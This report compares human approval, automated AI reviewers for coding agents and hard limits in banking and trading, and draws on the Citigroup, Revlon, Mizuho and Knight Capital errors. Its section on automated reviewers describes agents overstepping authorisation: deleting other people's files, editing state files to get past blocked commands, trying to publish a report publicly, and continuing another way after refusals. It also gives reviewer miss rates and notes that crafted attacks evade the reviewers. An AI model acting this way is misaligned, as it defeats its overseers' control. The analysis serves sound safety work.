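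Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them. Perhaps people check more when they have something concrete to look at, or perhaps careful people both inspect diffs and check actions. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 of their 583 responses because people had completed the survey too quickly, so the remaining respondents may be more careful than developers in general.

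Many approval prompts give people little to inspect. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called "setup.py", which looks routine but doesn't show the user what the script does. In the paper's sample of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had let actions run automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often prompts work.

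### Hospital drug alerts

Hospitals have a longer record of routine overriding. Their software checks prescriptions as doctors write them, and doctors dismiss most of its warnings about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2026) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings and write that poor acceptance, often linked to alert fatigue, limits their effectiveness. But a lot depends on how easily the doctor can proceed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged. Warnings, which required a revision or a written reason, stopped 54%, and mandatory blocks stopped 97%. These roughly correspond to a notification, a soft block and a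 hard block. The hospital may have used stronger alerts for clearer mistakes, which could explain some of the difference. Doctors also seemed readier to correct a slip than to change their judgement. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those where the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. If a doctor gave a reason while a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object before the prescription went through.

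### How an automated reviewer decides

Developers of coding agents have responded to careless approval by having an automated reviewer make most of the decisions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a project, and the agent drafts a command to delete branches from the team's shared server. Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take:

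1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, but auto mode suspends very broad rules like the "python" one.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model. It first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again and reasons through the case before it decides.

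The deletion takes the third route. The model should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it. But if the agent proposes cancelling "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewing model can't determine where the agent got the ID.

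The model has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover irreversible losses, sending data to outsiders, weakening security, trusting unknown code and changing shared systems. The user can authorise some of these actions by explicitly asking for them. But Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. To carry out one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

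When the model blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent is supposed to look for a safer way. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and left the decision to the user. An agent can also try to get around a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped making them and continued another way.

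After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each one. If no user is present, it shuts down. A person who takes over at this point has good reason to suspect a problem, as does a risk manager who reviews a blocked order under the European rules.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, runs Codex in a sandbox where it can read files and edit those in a chosen folder but can't use the network. A separate agent reviews only the actions that go beyond the sandbox, considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely consequences. As with auto mode, repeated denials stop the session.

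### How well automated reviewers perform in use

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

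That takes much less of users' attention, but nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Auto-review's approval rate is 99%, higher than the 97% for Claude Code's users. OpenAI also measured how often Auto-review accepted actions that users had approved, but if those users were clicking carelessly, Auto-review may have repeated some of their mistakes. A set of artificial cases in which an agent overreached is a better guide to safety, and Auto-review denied 90.3% of them.

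Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overreaching. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

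Sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026 provide the closest thing to a comparison of human and automated approval in real use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level of severity it tested.

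This evidence is weaker than it looks because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, ten of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

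Users also chose their own mode, and if they followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, the manual sessions included more work that could go badly wrong. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it. Some actions in "manual" sessions may have run under a user's broad rules without a prompt. The comparison therefore covers the two modes as people use them, and it can't show whether a person who reads each prompt does better or worse than the software.

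Both companies have also found that deliberately crafted attacks can get past their automated reviewers, and they continue to strengthen them.

### When the request doesn't state its limits

Automated reviewers do much worse when the user hasn't made clear what the agent may change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for jobs such as cancelling computing tasks or deleting old files. Each request had a clear goal but was deliberately vague about what the agent could change or how risky the change was. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

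Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the agent's changes never reached the reviewing model, because they were edits to files inside the project. An agent that couldn't delete something with a command sometimes got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. A trading agent could exploit a similar gap by raising the amount of a recurring investment, if the broker reviewed only new orders. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the model missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

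These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) adds that holding back an action may be the right decision when authorisation is ambiguous, so some of the actions counted as wrongly blocked may not be mistakes.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted without saying whose, and the reviewer approved the agent's attempt to delete another person's files as well. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

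Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. They resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | Unauthorised actions approved: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
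|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which neither a stronger model nor more background information did consistently. It also changed what the agents attempted, and none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

Codex's reviewer still sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it because it seemed minor. A reviewer might approve a small payment that nobody had agreed to for the same reason. The reviewers were also inconsistent, whereas a fixed limit on order value gives the same answer every time. Claude Code's reviewer was given the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, with the original requests, and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

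Reviewers also need to know what an action refers to. When the agents tried to cancel computing jobs by number, stating the limits didn't help much until Yang and colleagues showed the reviewing models the earlier output that identified each job's owner. The miss rate then fell from 60% to 4%. An automated reviewer for an accounts office would need to see the invoice behind a request to "pay invoice 4471".

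A request for $200 of a fund states its most important limit. An automated reviewer that sees both the request and a draft order for $2,000 has the information to catch the extra zero, but the broker's own checks lack that information. The AmPermBench results are a better guide to what might go wrong with a request to "move my savings into something safer", which doesn't specify the amount, the products or the timing. The customer could add the missing limits. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but real customers would have to think of the limits themselves. In Yan's experiment, most people who could set rules in advance chose "ask" instead.

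## Trading and payment errors that people had approved

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion and approved it on successive screens. Automated limits stopped more than half of the order before it could trade. The error caused a flash crash, which led ESMA to review firms' pre-trade controls. The case is especially useful here because human approval and hard limits acted on the same order.

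The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority investigated Citigroup's London trading firm and fined it a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader was offsetting part of the risk from a client's trade worth more than $1 billion. The tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order into the order system by hand. The screen had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field by mistake. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created 349 orders in 13 countries, worth a total of $444 billion.

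The trader did check the size. The field that normally showed the basket's value was wrong because the index price feed was down and the system used a price of −1 instead. The field read −58,000,000, which is what the trader expected for a sale of $58 million, so looking at it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

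The system then listed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could scroll through the rest in batches of 18 but didn't have to. The two buttons were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override.

The warning about the basket's total value might have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Because of the same missing data, it showed only a message that the system couldn't find the value.

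The last screen, the "Final Trade Confirmation", did show the total value of the orders that remained after the hard blocks had removed the largest ones. It was about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". The warning pop-up had appeared at 08:56 and the selling algorithm started at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two screens. Reading all 711 warnings at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

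### What each layer stopped

The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems, using the figures from both notices.

| Layer | What happened | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's own check | The trader read a field that wrongly showed −58,000,000 | None | $444bn |
| Soft blocks | The trader overrode all of them with one click | None | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | The system cancelled 58 of the 349 orders | $248bn | $196bn |
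| Final confirmation | The trader accepted a total of about $196bn | None | $196bn |
| Entry to the algorithm | The system rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions | Four controls suspended 242 orders that had begun to trade | $163bn | $24.6bn |
| Live monitoring | Two teams received alerts, but neither stopped the orders | None | $24.6bn |
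| Trader's cancellation | The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30 | Everything still unsold | None |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The amounts in the table overstate how much trading each automated control prevented. The algorithm was set to spread its sales over the whole day, so most of the $189 billion wouldn't have traded in the first 14 minutes anyway. If it had sold at an even pace over the remaining seven and a half hours, it would have sold almost $6 billion by the time the trader cancelled. On that rough estimate, the suspensions prevented a few billion dollars of sales, not $163 billion. They would have prevented much more if the trader had taken longer to notice the error.

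Using a slow algorithm may have limited the loss as much as any of the safeguards did, although nobody chose it for that purpose. An AI agent that sends its whole order at once would leave people much less time to step in.

### Limits that were missing or too high

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock's order separately. Citigroup's system blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. The orders the trader intended would have averaged about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times that size.

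The European desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that the New York block would have stopped the entire basket. A limit based on how many of a company's shares usually trade in a day would also have stopped it. Citigroup had such a limit for orders sent straight to the market, but not for orders sent through its algorithms.

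One of the suspension controls was also too loose. It stopped trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. These changes would stop the same error from happening again, but they would be less effective against ordinary ones. If a trader adds one zero to a $58 million basket, the total is $580 million, well below the $4 billion limit. Citigroup can't lower that limit to $100 million, because the desk sometimes has good reason to trade much more. Catching an error of this size would still depend on a soft block and on the trader reading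 it.

The $2,000 order for a customer who asked for $200 poses the same difficulty, but an automated reviewer could compare that order with the customer's written request. Citigroup's order system had no record of the intended $58 million except the number entered in the wrong field.

### How the trader found the mistake

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to notice orders like this as they traded. The first was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year, and was on leave that day. It had handed its work to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk's system produced 284 alerts within six seconds of the start, one for each order above $25 million, but nobody escalated them. The desk noticed that markets were falling and searched the newswires and called Citigroup's own trading desks to find out why, but it didn't connect the fall to the alerts.

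The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader caught the error while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting it to show that Citigroup had a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. The trader went back to the order system and found the mistake, but needed several attempts and another three and a half minutes to cancel the order.

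The same person who had missed the error on three screens recognised it almost immediately on a fourth. The risk system's figure was a single number rather than one warning among hundreds. It was based on Citigroup's actual trades, and it contradicted what the trader believed.

### Earlier warnings at Citigroup

Citigroup had good reason to doubt its soft blocks before 2022. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in this order system were appropriate. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that would have revealed a problem with a $12.5 million basket. A software update had wrongly put price limits on the orders. The trader said the desk saw this pop-up often, which sounds like approval fatigue. The trader noticed that the orders were taking too long, talked to a colleague and fixed them. The loss was small.

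The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes failures of the automated controls:

- In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff on another desk, who didn't know about the sale, split the purchase into smaller orders and sent the first one. The purchase pushed up the price with no sale to offset it, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.
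- Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a limit on the size of quotes about 985 times without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. They raised it in 31 cases. They didn't know that they needed approval.
- In January 2021 staff switched off a check that they considered redundant, and a software bug switched off several others with it, including the check for duplicate orders. In May one client's order turned into more than a million small ones, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders before Citigroup's monitoring staff did, because the disabled check was also the source of their alerts.

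These cases count against simply preferring automated limits. In the first, the limit worked, but people bypassed it for what seemed like a good reason. In the second, the people constrained by the limit could change it. In the third, the limit had been off for four months, and the lack of alerts looked just like normal operation. A broker that relies on hard limits for its customers' agents needs to test those limits regularly with orders that should be blocked.

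### Three approvals for one payment

The trader in 2022 approved an order that nobody else had checked. Requiring a second or third person to approve can still fail to prevent an error. Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, already required this for large payments in August 2020, when it was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

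The trial court's ruling of February 2021 describes how the error got past three people. One entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. The software could pay the interest only by also processing the loan's full principal, so staff had to direct the principal to an internal account by entering that account in three separate fields. They filled in only one, and all three people believed this was enough. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without giving the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning matched what the manager expected.

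This could happen without anyone being careless. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But if they share a false belief about how the software works, the second misses the same errors as the first. A third reviewer with the same training adds very little. Showing the manager a single line with the total about to leave the bank might have protected Citibank more.

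Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, after the lenders had received the money. Some returned about $385 million. Ten investment managers refused to return roughly $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so full repayment was a large windfall for them.

The trial court let the lenders keep the money because Revlon did owe it to them. An appeals court overturned this ruling in September 2022, holding that the debt wasn't yet due and that such an unusual payment should have made the lenders suspicious, as Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports. Citibank settled with the last of the ten that December, according to the case page for Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Resolving the dispute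 over a payment that three people had approved took more than two years.

A small firm whose agent overpays a supplier would have a similar legal problem with far less money to spend on lawyers.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, a much larger error that cost it nothing. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, traces the error to software that screens for possible sanctions violations, which had wrongly stopped four payments totalling $280 to an account in Brazil. Citigroup cleared the payments quickly, but they stayed stuck in its system.

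Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete and didn't. A second employee, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error, and Citigroup processed the credit at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and Citigroup reversed it several hours later.

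Only one person reviewed the request, and that reviewer missed the error. News reports often say that two people missed it and a third caught it, which makes human review sound partly successful. But the first of the two had made the error, and the third caught it while looking at balances, not while approving a request.

No money left the bank. A Citigroup spokesperson told Lake that a payment of this size could not have been executed and that other controls would have stopped the funds from leaving. This is plausible because $81 trillion was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value. But a payment limit or a glance at the bank's balances would probably not have revealed a smaller error, such as entering $28,000 instead of $280.

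The false refusal moved a routine payment from a system that staff knew to an unfamiliar one, a problem that a simple comparison of detection rates doesn't measure. An AI agent's blocked payments could cause the same problem if an accounts clerk has to re-enter them by hand.

### A warning screen in Tokyo

On 8 December 2005, a client of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities wanted to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company on its first day of trading, for ¥610,000. An employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. Only 14,500 J-Com shares existed. According to Japan Times Weekly, a warning that the order was abnormal appeared on the screen, but the employee carried on.

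As in the SEC's example of a swapped price and quantity, a limit on order value couldn't have caught this mistake. A price check normally would have, but the Tokyo Stock Exchange had no price limits for a new share until its first trade. It also didn't cap the number of shares in an order. The Nihon Keizai Shimbun's *TSE Mulls Emergency Steps To Prevent Turmoil After Mizuho Sec Blunder* (2005) and the newspaper's later reports quote an exchange official saying that such a cap would have slowed the system down.

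Mizuho tried to cancel the order, but the exchange's software rejected the cancellations, a fault the exchange later admitted. Two accounts agree on the rejection but differ on how Mizuho discovered its error. Gruber (2005) quotes a Los Angeles Times report that Mizuho's traders realised their mistake within 85 seconds and tried four times to cancel. Japan Times Weekly reports that Mizuho noticed only after the exchange telephoned. Mizuho had recognised the error and could in principle stop the order, but cancelling it depended on the exchange's software.

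Mizuho started buying the shares back instead. This took about ten minutes to end the selling, according to SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a summary of the later appeal. By then Mizuho had sold many times more shares than existed, and it eventually had to compensate some buyers in cash. It lost about ¥40 billion, or $340 million at the time.

The courts awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion of the roughly ¥41.5 billion it claimed from the exchange, leaving it to bear about three quarters of the claimed loss (Mondo Visione, *Notice Regarding Judgment In Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2013). In upholding the award, the presiding judge blamed the exchange for failing to suspend trading promptly (The Japan Times, *TSE ¥11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld*, 2013).

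UBS Warburg's Japanese broker had already made this error in 2001. It tried to trade 16 shares of the advertising company Dentsu at ¥610,000, also on the share's first day of trading, and entered 610,000 shares at ¥16. That same year, Deutsche Securities entered an order for 90,000 Isuzu shares as 90 million. The Nihon Keizai Shimbun reports that employees overlooked on-screen warnings in both cases. After J-Com, Morgan Stanley and Nikko Citigroup said they would block orders larger than the number of shares a company had issued, instead of only showing a warning.

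### What the approvers could see

| Case | What approvers saw | Independence of the approvals | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup basket, 2022 | 18 of 711 warnings, then the correct remaining total | None; one trader approved their own order | Hard blocks, suspensions, slow selling, then the trader |
| Revlon payment, 2020 | A warning with no amount | Three people who shared one misunderstanding | Voluntary returns, an appeal and settlements |
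| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | An amount field pre-filled with zeros, on the first employee's screen | One separate checker | A third employee who looked at balances |
| J-Com order, 2005 | A warning that the order was abnormal | No second approver in the published accounts | Mizuho's own purchases of the shares |

Better information would probably have helped most with the Revlon payment, where nobody saw the crucial number. It would probably have helped less with the two trading errors, because the Citigroup trader continued after seeing a total of $196 billion and the Mizuho employee continued after seeing a warning about the mistaken order.

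The J-Com order is the clearest sign that these errors weren't hard to spot. Many people elsewhere in the market quickly realised it was a mistake, and some bought shares to profit from it. Like the Mizuho employee, they could see the price and quantity on offer, but they were asking what this strange order meant, while the employee was trying to get a client's order into the market. Li, Dai and colleagues suggested much the same explanation for people who approve an AI agent's actions.

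The people who found Citigroup's 2022 and 2024 errors were looking at the consequences, either a position or a set of balances. Unlike another approval prompt, this kind of check doesn't repeat the assumptions behind the original request, and a large error tends to stand out in a total. But it comes after the action. Citigroup could reverse an entry between two of its own accounts within hours, but its trader could only stop further sales, and Citibank had to sue.

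For an agent that pays invoices, this suggests holding approved payments for a few hours and showing the account holder what the balance will be after they go out. The account holder could then see the effect of a mistaken payment in time to prevent the loss. A delay is less practical for trades, where waiting can itself lose money, so trading depends more on limits that take effect immediately.

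### The errors that approval prevented

The Citigroup table shows that human approval can fail badly, but not that it usually does. In the table, automated limits stopped $248 billion of the order and the trader's approval stopped nothing, but this comparison is unfair to the trader. The hard blocks could stop part of the order, while approval could only stop all of it or none. If the trader had clicked "Cancel all", there would have been no crash to investigate and no data for the table. Approval will therefore have stopped nothing in any accident that leads to a report like this one.

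The same selection affects the evidence on automated limits. When a basket limit rejects a $444 billion order, there is also no accident to report, so New York's limit may have stopped several such orders since 2013 or none at all.

Accident reports, however detailed, can't show what share of mistaken payments reviewers catch, because they include only the ones reviewers missed. Suppose a bank's reports contain 100 mistaken payments that passed review. The reviewers may have seen 200 mistaken payments and caught half, or seen 10,000 and caught 99%. The reports would look the same in both cases, but without reviewers the bank would have had 200 accidents in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

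Records of near misses fill only part of the gap. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report described by The Irish Times. Former regulators and bank risk managers called near misses of that size unusual in the US banking industry, but banks don't have to report them to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public count for comparison. The term also covers only cases in which the bank processed the wrong amount and then recovered the money, so the records include errors that got past approval but not those that an official spotted and sent back.

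Besides the catches at Citigroup, the published record includes one by UBS's Tokyo branch, which stopped buying during the J-Com episode when it noticed that it had bought more shares than the company had issued. Its overseas offices had kept sending orders until then, and UBS had made about ¥12 billion, which it later agreed to give up. This too was a check on a total after the trades had happened. None of the accounts of these four cases mentions an approver who refused a mistaken order or payment before it went through, but we would expect that even if such refusals happened every day.

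Firms could collect the missing evidence themselves. Each time Citigroup's pop-up appeared, the trader chose between overriding the warnings and cancelling the orders. A log of those choices that also marked which cancelled orders had been mistakes would show how many errors the warnings helped traders catch. Brokers that ask customers to approve an agent's orders could keep a similar record by asking customers who discard a draft whether it was wrong or they had changed their minds.

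## What inspections and enforcement show about pre-trade limits

Inspectors examine a firm's limits whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they can find weak controls before they cause an accident. European reviews found pre-trade limits at most firms, but US inspectors keep finding limits that are too high to stop many orders or that nobody can justify.

### What FINRA's examiners found

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists faults that FINRA found in US brokers' limits. Some brokers had set credit, capital or order-size thresholds that were unreasonable for their business. Others had no records to show why their thresholds were reasonable. Because the US rule names no dollar amounts, an examiner can't easily judge a $5 million limit without a record of the reasons for it, and an employee who has to revise the limit later can't easily judge it either.

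Brokers may raise a client's threshold during the day, but some did so without approval or a recorded reason, or had no procedure for lowering it afterward. Suppose a broker raises an account's daily threshold from $10,000 to $50,000 for one large purchase and forgets to lower it. If an AI agent trading in that account gets stuck in a loop a month later, it can enter $50,000 of orders before the threshold stops it, instead of $10,000.

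FINRA also criticises firms that rely on several separate control systems and never consider a client's total activity. A client with five connections to the market, each limited to 60 messages a minute, can send 300 a minute without breaching any limit. Other firms exempted whole types of order from their price checks, or used an exchange's controls without understanding how they worked.

The previous year's edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule* listed nearly the same faults. FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each one, so the repetition could mean that the faults are widespread or that a minority of firms keep making the same mistakes.

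### Reviews in Europe

ESMA reviewed pre-trade controls with national regulators in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA described these controls as widespread but uneven in a briefing that gives no figures for how many firms fell short.

Finland's regulator, the FIN-FSA, published more detail about its part of the review in *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025). It found that firms generally had the required controls, but at some of them the compliance staff appeared to have no role in the controls, and at one firm the risk managers had none either. This left the people who ran the trading in charge of the limits on it. The findings rely on firms' own answers, so they could understate the problem.

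The UK regulator, the FCA, reached a more favourable conclusion in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many applied the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the limits. Some firms hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for the limits, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms didn't understand well how the suppliers had developed them. A retail broker whose agents run on an AI company's model could easily have the same problem.

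These firms may have done better because they lose their own money when a limit fails. The FCA's review method may also have contributed to the better result. The FCA read firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings, but it doesn't mention sending test orders to see whether the limits stopped them. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it used attestations, or formal assurances, to make sure two firms made progress. By September 2025 it had sent no further data requests.

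### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million while processing 212 small customer orders. The US market access rule had been in force for about a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened.

Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

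In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to handle a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the retail orders arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders long after the customers' orders were complete.

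Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each child order would probably have stopped very little.

People at Knight had several chances to prevent the loss or reduce it:

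| When | Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving the counting function | Knight didn't retest it |
| Late July 2012 | Have a second technician check the installation | Knight had no procedure requiring this |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | Read 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acted on them; they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
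| When the market opened | Investigate a sudden build-up of shares in one account | Senior staff saw it but couldn't quickly find the source |
| During the trading | Disconnect the router | Staff tried to repair it while it kept trading |

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

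The most important missing control was an automatic limit on Knight's total exposure. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but breaching it didn't stop any orders. If the positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

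Knight also had no check comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. ESMA now expects firms to run this kind of check on child orders. Knight did have a price limit, but it exempted all 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls for the new rule and concluded that they were sufficient. The department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce real quotes. It changed that desk's system and checklist but didn't consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

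Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The case shows how quickly losses can grow without a hard limit on total exposure. It also shows that a firm can lack such a limit even when the law requires one and the firm has reviewed its own compliance.

### Orders that bypassed the limits

More recent enforcement cases involve firms that had limits but left gaps in them. The broker Instinet settled one such case in February 2026 for $1.2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, according to FINRA (2026). Instinet's software was supposed to stop clients from exceeding their total credit limits, but a coding problem kept it from doing so when an Instinet trader manually chose where to send an order and included instructions for allocating it to accounts.

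A similar gap existed at Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024. Its price check didn't apply to orders that clients had amended electronically, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. At both firms the gap affected orders that a person had changed or redirected. A broker that lets customers edit an AI agent's draft before approving it should therefore test that edited orders still go through every check.

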